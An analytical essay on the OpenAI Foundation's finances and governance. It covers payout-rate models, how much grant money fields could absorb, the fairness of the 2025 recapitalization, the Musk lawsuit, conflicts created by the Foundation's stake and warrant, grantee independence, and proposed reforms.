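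Suppose that doubling a year's grants halves the good done by the last dollar, and that money loses 5% of its usefulness each year. The best payout is then exactly 5% of assets a year, however fast the shares grow. If the yearly loss is 15%, the best payout is 15%. Faster growth raises the return on saving, but it also makes the foundation richer in the future, when each extra dollar will therefore do less good. Under these assumptions, the two effects cancel out.

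With other assumptions about diminishing returns, growth does matter. The table below gives the best constant payout in each case for a foundation that plans to exist indefinitely.

| Value of the last dollar after annual grants double | Money loses 5% of its usefulness a year, flat shares | Same, 20% growth | Money loses 15% a year, flat shares | Same, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% of what it was | 9.8% | Nothing yet | 27.8% | 13.3% |
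| 50% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 11% | 7.8% | 15.8% |

The 20% columns exaggerate the effect of growth, since no company can grow that fast forever. But they show how Townsend and Davidmanheim can both imagine the share price rising fast and reach opposite conclusions. In Townsend's example, a dollar is about equally useful however much the Foundation spends, as in the top row or beyond it. Davidmanheim thinks a vast budget would be very hard to spend well, as in the bottom row.

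In the middle row, a 0.6% payout makes sense only if money loses just 0.6% of its usefulness a year. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that AI is about to change medicine, work and security. A board could defend 0.6% by assuming that growth will continue and returns hardly diminish, but then it couldn't say that good projects are too scarce to spend more, because that would mean returns diminish quickly.

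### What models of AI risk recommend

Researchers have built more detailed models for funders who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that these funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimated that they were spending at most 3%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* is more cautious. In its model, the best policy is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3% a year once the median expected date is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds that the best rate in the model stays at or below 5% even if AGI is likely soon, though its author admits that the model isn't correct.

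Both models are about reducing AI risk, so they apply poorly to grants for Alzheimer's research or local charities. Even so, neither supports a 0.6% payout for a funder who thinks AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer found that, in most cases, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment returns. Even that baseline would have required the Foundation to give away at least $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

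*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models futures ranging from human extinction to extreme abundance. It similarly concludes that the world as a whole invests far too little in AI safety and should immediately spend substantially more. This supports spending early, but it doesn't show whether the field could put an extra $5 billion to use next year.

A funder should also plan for AGI arriving later, not only soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that building up AI safety research in China would take a long time and looks more valuable if AGI comes later. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques look more valuable if it comes soon. Some of the slow work has to start now to be ready in time, so uncertainty about the date is a reason to fund both kinds of work rather than wait.

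### How much could the funded fields absorb?

For now, the Foundation's small staff limits how fast it can spend. Häberli pointed out to Davidmanheim that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion from 2014 to mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. By that standard, $1 billion is ambitious for a new foundation's first year of large-scale giving.

Other funders have spent much more. The Gates Foundation has $77.6 billion in assets, according to Vox, and a budget of about $9 billion a year, or almost 12% of those assets. It has about 2,000 staff and decades of experience. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave away about $7 billion in 2025 with a very small team, mostly through large unrestricted gifts to established charities. A small staff therefore limits some kinds of giving much more than others. Davidmanheim suggests that the OpenAI Foundation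 could give through GiveWell, Coefficient Giving or the Gates Foundation while it builds its own team.

AI safety would be the hardest of the foundation's fields to expand quickly. Recent funds for outside researchers have been small. The AI Safety Fund is just over $10 million, and Vox mentions a $7.5 million grant that OpenAI announced in February 2026 alongside other technology companies. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 researchers for a year. The field would probably need several years to train that many people and find supervisors for them, but it could use money for computing power sooner. Davidmanheim argues that the company should pay for alignment research itself, which would leave the Foundation with the smaller job of funding independent work.

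Biosecurity funders could spend money faster because much of the work is making and storing physical goods. If a reusable respirator costs $30, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Factories would need time to fill such an order, but a funder wouldn't have to create a new research field first. Better ventilation for hospitals and schools could cost far more.

Medical research, the largest of the three, has had trouble before when rapid growth in its funding stopped. The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion, and universities used the money to build laboratories and train more scientists. When the growth stopped, there were too many applicants for the grants available, and the success rate fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. The field could absorb several billion dollars a year from the Foundation, but a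 budget that rose and fell with OpenAI's share price could do lasting damage.

Community nonprofits could also use more money. Giving the average grant to every applicant in the first People-First AI Fund's open call would have cost about $580 million. This is an upper limit on what those applicants could have used well, because some applications were surely weak.

The Foundation could spend much larger sums on global health if its purpose allows it to fund work with little connection to AI. Davidmanheim says that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for around $5,000 and could perhaps use another $1 billion. He thinks that with ten times as much, GiveWell could fund projects that cost $6,000 per life saved, but he offers no evidence that costs would rise so little. His claim that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, could use billions more is more plausible.

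Together, these fields could probably use $8 billion to $10 billion a year within a few years, mostly for medicine and physical defences against pandemics. There is much less evidence that the Foundation could spend $20 billion or more well in 2027. To do so, it would have to make very large gifts through other organisations or interpret its mission much more broadly.

### What the Foundation has said about its pace

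The Foundation describes itself as moving quickly. In his March 2026 update for OpenAI, Taylor wrote that the Foundation would invest the $1 billion "as we quickly ramp up" and would "build, learn, and refine" its approach. In a recruitment notice that summer, the Foundation promised "the urgency of a startup" and programmes that could "sustain and compound" progress over time. These statements would fit a payout of either 1% or 10%, and the Foundation has announced no annual target beyond March 2027.

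Häberli proposes a more useful standard in his reply to Davidmanheim. He would like the Foundation to commit publicly to a steep increase in spending, perhaps reaching 5% of assets by 2028, though he doesn't think it had to reach 5% in its first year. Davidmanheim considers 2028 far too late for an organisation that expects AGI so soon. He would be satisfied if the Foundation spent its promised $25 billion within two years, or $12.5 billion a year.

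The two are closer than they sound. On assets of $200 billion, Häberli's target comes to $10 billion in 2028. To reach that from its recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year, the Foundation would have to approve about $4 billion in 2027 and two and a half times that in 2028. That would be very fast growth for any grantmaker, but the board could slow down if the quality of proposals fell, and it would have to explain why.

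## Does the public benefit from this arrangement?

The public benefits, but by much less than the size of the Foundation's stake suggests. If OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion, the Foundation's 22.3% stake gains about $22 billion, and the other $78 billion goes to Microsoft, employees and other investors. The Foundation has recently approved grants worth about 1.1% of its equity a year. At that rate, the gain would add roughly $245 million a year for charity.

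OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, promised that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "commensurate with" the company's "revenues and profits". The Foundation's recent pace of $1.5 billion a year is about 3% of the company's annualised revenue. The company has no profits yet, so revenue is the only available comparison.

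The nonprofit also paid for its shares by giving up a claim that might have been worth more.

### Was the 2025 exchange fair?

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. It also had a capped stake of its own. OpenAI says the nonprofit received this stake in 2019 in return for assets of equal fair market value, based on an independent valuation. In 2025 the nonprofit exchanged both interests for 26% of the company and the warrant.

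The value of the old claim depends on the total that investors could earn before they reached their caps, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the finance columnist Matt Levine, and thinks it was too low. Later investors added to the total. The table therefore uses both Levine's figure and $1 trillion. It treats OpenAI's lifetime profits as a single sum and leaves out dilution and the nonprofit's own capped stake.

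| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Old claim, if caps total $272 billion | Old claim, if caps total $1 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain on the warrant |

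The exchange made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if it does extremely well. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, but that figure was an average over very different possible outcomes. Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $4.1 trillion, which averages $500 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would then have been worth $383 billion with the lower caps and $310 billion with the higher ones. The new stake was worth $130 billion in either case.

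The critics are probably right that the nonprofit was underpaid, if they are right that most of OpenAI's value lay in a small chance of enormous success. OpenAI's leaders encouraged that belief for years. Obsolete cites calculations, based on work by University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, that put OpenAI's value after AGI at $30.9 trillion, with less than 1% going to Microsoft and most of the rest to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz calls that projection "deeply silly" but still thinks the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The lower figure is close to the gap in the example above. The higher figure is possible only if OpenAI was worth far more than $500 billion, because a nonprofit that owned all of a $500 billion company and got back $130 billion would have lost $370 billion.

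The warrant gives the Foundation back some of the upside. According to Obsolete, The Information reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. Even if those shares were worth $500 billion, the Foundation would have less than half of what its old claim would have paid at that value.

The advocacy group Public Citizen proposed a different test in its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. It argued that OpenAI should pay the nonprofit at least the difference between what the company would be worth to investors without the caps and what it would be worth with them. This is a sensible test because removing a cap mostly moves money from the nonprofit to investors, so the investors' gain should be close to the nonprofit's loss. But nobody was buying capped shares at a known price in late 2025, so the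 test gives no firmer answer than the other methods.

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI also had a value. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, written when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, valuation experts couldn't say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, partly because it might be entitled to less than half of the profits while having full legal control. In February 2025, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. The Foundation ended up with a stake worth more than Musk's offer and still appoints the company's board, so the full price a buyer would pay for control is too high a standard for judging what it received.

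The nonprofit did lose one kind of control that is hard to price. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI technology, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's inventions excluded AGI. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and never sold it. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032 even after OpenAI reaches AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", but accepts that nonprofit ownership of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

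OpenAI argues that the old structure kept it from raising enough money. It told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because they couldn't get ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the deal went through. If the choice was between 26% of a well-funded company and a larger claim on one that fell behind, the exchange could have been good for the nonprofit even if it got a low price for what it gave up.

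That argument justifies selling uncapped shares to new investors, but it is a much weaker reason to lift the caps for people who had already invested, as Mowshowitz argues. Some early investors could have asked for their money back, but few would have wanted a refund on shares that had risen several times in value. The nonprofit could at least have charged them for the change.

### How the states judged the price

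Jennings had the investment bank Moelis analyse the deal. That gives her decision some weight, since Moelis was working for the state and could presumably see terms that the critics couldn't. But the Delaware Department of Justice announced the result without giving a valuation of the old claim, the caps or the warrant, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

California relied more heavily on OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object, partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He also made his decision conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, so a serious omission could give the state grounds to reopen the matter.

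Fairness may also have been too low a standard, since a charity can sell a hospital at a fair price and still harm the hospital's patients. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to show that the restructuring would advance its mission. That would have meant comparing a nonprofit with full control and little cash to one with less control and a great deal of stock. No public document from either state makes that comparison in detail.

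### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a court ruling on these questions, but it failed because he filed it too late. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a binding promise to use gifts for a stated purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves by turning a research charity into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

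After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours in May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

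The verdict favored OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that the exchange was fair. The jury didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, let alone whether 26% was enough. The attorneys general weren't parties to the case, and they have a much clearer right than a former donor to sue over charitable assets. In April 2025, California had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

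### Does wealth make the Foundation a weaker overseer?

A listing at $1 trillion would make the Foundation's stake worth about $260 billion before dilution, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation's directors can't keep any of that money, so they are less tempted by it than an ordinary investor would be. But they have made pledges and hired staff, and they would find it unpleasant to block a product if that meant cutting grants to Alzheimer's researchers.

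The warrant adds a second, less obvious pressure, because any warrant of this kind makes gambling more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share price starts at $1, and the Foundation owns 26 shares and can buy 15 more at $10 each. On a cautious path, the price is certain to reach $9, and the Foundation's holding is worth $234. On a fast path, the price has an equal chance of reaching $16 or staying at $1. An ordinary shareholder should prefer the cautious path, since the average price on the fast path is only $8.50. But the Foundation's holding is worth more on the fast path, $266 on average, because the warrant adds $90 if the price reaches $16 and loses nothing if it stays at $1.

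The old structure had the same flaw, though critics of the exchange rarely mention it. The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps also paid off only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. If the caps were worth as much as those who want them back believe, restoring them would also give the nonprofit a very large reward for speed.

The main safeguard is the mission-only rule for safety decisions, which forbids directors to weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a natural reading directors can't consider its wealth. A director could still argue that money for grants serves the mission. The attorneys general could rule out that argument by confirming that the Foundation's endowment is irrelevant to a safety decision.

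Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not covering lobbying, where the interests of shareholders and the public can also diverge. Public Citizen points out that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was essential, but by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. The Foundation could replace directors who approve such lobbying, but its stake in the company would probably be worth more if the lobbying succeeded.

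In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the attorneys general made the company adopt, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would be a more severe test, because it could destroy most of the value of the Foundation's shares in a week. The promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the group Not For Private Gain doesn't consider it legally binding. The group has asked OpenAI to disclose how it would keep the promise.

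One good argument for the arrangement is that most other leading AI developers have no charity that can block a release. Nor would an overseer with less money necessarily be more willing to confront the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had almost no money in 2023, and its directors still lost the dispute over Altman to employees whose own shares were at stake. A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line" in an ongoing share sale. OpenAI's lawyers deny that money motivated the staff. Either way, making the Foundation poorer would not change the employees' incentives.

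### Can grantees criticise the company?

The Foundation wants to pay independent institutions to test AI models. One of them might have to publish a finding that lowers the value of the Foundation's endowment, and then ask the Foundation for another grant.

Other industries have a long record of funding research about their own products. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of those whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The effect is smaller in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of drugs and medical devices and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Standard measures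 of study quality didn't explain the difference, so peer review wouldn't reliably catch it.

The comparisons with tobacco and drug companies are inexact. Tobacco companies often chose authors who already agreed with them, and drug companies may design the trials they pay for. The Foundation is a charity with a duty to the public, and a grantee that picks its own questions has more independence than a contractor. But an AI safety laboratory may also need the company's permission to study unreleased models, so it could lose its access as well as its grant.

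The Foundation's best safeguards so far are in its community grants, which are unrestricted and don't depend on using OpenAI's products. These safeguards matter least there, because an arts group rarely produces findings that a funder might want to suppress. The Foundation has not disclosed who received its first grants for research on model safety, or on what terms. Those terms should let grantees publish without permission from the Foundation or OpenAI, and the grants should last several years. Their size also matters, because a laboratory with a $10 million budget could survive losing a $2 million grant but not a $6 million one.

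A more thorough solution is to let somebody else choose the grantees. The Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set up in 1980 and fund jointly, studies air pollution under a board that neither side controls. Industry had attacked two major studies linking fine particles to early death, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed their findings. An AI version could pool money from the Foundation, other developers and a government. It would take longer to set up than a direct grant, and the Foundation would have less say over what it studied.

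OpenAI can argue that a researcher with compromised funding is better than no researcher. That is true where nobody else will pay, but less true if the Foundation becomes such a large funder that nearly everyone in the field, including people it has never funded, hopes for a grant from it.

### Do grants buy goodwill?

Two studies suggest that grants from a company's foundation can serve the company's political interests. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) found that the foundations of large US companies give more in the districts of members of Congress who matter to the company, and estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving is politically motivated. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same economists and Hackinen, found a similar pattern in comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit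 became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's. Regulators' explanations of the final rules were also closer to the company's views when its recent grantees had commented.

Those foundations are legally separate from the companies but usually follow their interests. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen expects the OpenAI Foundation to work the same way. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a nonprofit coalition critical of the restructuring, asked the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

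The OpenAI nonprofit's future grants were part of the case for letting the company's restructuring go ahead. In a 2025 letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI listed its partnerships with California nonprofits and the Californians on its advisory commission. It also said it had invited every organisation behind the petition against it to suggest how the nonprofit could help. The memorandum Bonta signed that October mentions the "meaningful benefits to the state" that the nonprofit could bring. None of this is improper, since a charity regulator has good reason to ask what a charity will do.

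The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI also sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics during litigation over its restructuring. A small charity that sees both the subpoenas and the grants might well decide not to criticize the company.

The grants look less strategic than critics feared. In May 2025 Obsolete predicted that the nonprofit would spend most of its money on OpenAI services for groups that could cause the company trouble, such as California nonprofits. The Foundation has instead put most of its announced money into medicine, economic research and defences against AI risks, and its community grants are in cash and spread across the country. Either a political strategy or a fair national competition could produce that geographic spread, so a record of which applicants had criticised OpenAI, and how they fared, would be better evidence.

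If a grant lets a legal aid office help 500 more tenants, those tenants benefit even if OpenAI made the grant to win goodwill. But the grant does harm if that goodwill leads legislators or advocates to accept weaker rules for AI, which affects far more people than the grants do.

### What would reform fix, and at what cost?

The simplest proposal is a voluntary payout floor. The Foundation could promise to distribute 1% of its assets in the first year, rising by one percentage point a year to 5%, with assets valued at a three-year average so that a jump or crash in the share price wouldn't disrupt its budget. Its recent rate of giving already meets the first-year target. A floor would stop the board from putting off grants indefinitely, but it would also force the Foundation to sell shares in bad years and might lead it to approve weak projects to reach the target. The board could easily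 drop a voluntary promise, so the commitment would be more binding as an amendment to the California memorandum, which a San Francisco court can enforce.

Gradual diversification would improve oversight more. If the Foundation sold 10% of its remaining shares each year for five years, it would keep 59% of them, so a fall in the share price would cost it about two-fifths less. With a $200 billion stake, it would have to sell $20 billion of shares in the first year, which is probably too much before a stock market listing. The Foundation would also miss part of any later rise, and other stockholders could more easily remove a director against its wishes. They would need about 77% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, instead of 86%.

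Selling shares wouldn't remove the incentive to gamble that the warrant creates, but the Foundation could remove it by exchanging the warrant for ordinary shares. At the tax filing's value of $26.8 billion for the warrant, the Foundation would get about 3% of the company at the $852 billion valuation. But it would give up its extra claim in the scenarios where the old profit caps would have paid it the most.

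Some proposals would separate grantmaking from control. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI was considering a new board for its charity, according to Mowshowitz's *The Mask Comes Off*. Public Citizen wanted to go further and dissolve the nonprofit, or at least give the payment for the profit caps to new, independent charities. The Foundation could still separate grantmaking from control by keeping its Class N shares and giving its ordinary shares to another grantmaker.

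Moving the Foundation's endowment to a new charity would help with several problems. The new charity's directors could fund the company's critics without having a company to protect, and the Foundation's directors could block a release without worrying about the value of an endowment. Because its money would come from a single source, the new charity would probably be a private foundation and so have to pay out 5% a year. It might need to sell a few shares to get below the 20% limit on business holdings. The main drawback is that the Foundation would have very little money of its own to hire safety staff and would depend on what the company had agreed to supply, so it should keep a few billion dollars in cash. The Foundation's directors would also have to agree to give away most of what they control.

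Disclosure is the easiest reform. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant and the documents that define the safety committee's powers. The Foundation could also publish a yearly account of the shares it sold, their prices and the buyers, and a full list of grants with amounts and conditions, though it might have to delay details of some biosecurity grants. This would let outsiders check the funding of safety research and the price of the 2025 exchange, but it wouldn't make anyone act on the findings.

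A stock market listing would bring about some of this, because large shareholders in US public companies must report their trades. Fortune (2026) published an opinion piece in July urging the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause OpenAI's listing or set conditions on it until the company explains what could go wrong with its governance. The commission has instead proposed requiring less disclosure from the most valuable new listings. Its job is also to protect investors, so it might warn them that the Foundation could halt a profitable model, whereas the public worries that the Foundation won't do so.

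Only legislation could bind a board that refuses all of these measures. Congress could apply a payout rule to public charities that control a business and own more than, say, $10 billion of its stock, while letting them keep control of the business. That threshold would exempt most universities and hospitals. But a law that affects so few organisations is easy to portray as an attack on one of them, and a charity near the threshold could rearrange its holdings to avoid the rule.

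States could also make a public benefit corporation's mission easier to enforce. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that the form is "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond profit. Yet Obsolete reported in 2025 that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission. Only shareholders can sue on these grounds, and at OpenAI the shareholder with the best reason to sue is the Foundation, which appointed the directors it would be suing. Delaware could give its attorney general the same right, but companies would then face lawsuits over vague promises, and some would probably choose to be ordinary corporations instead.
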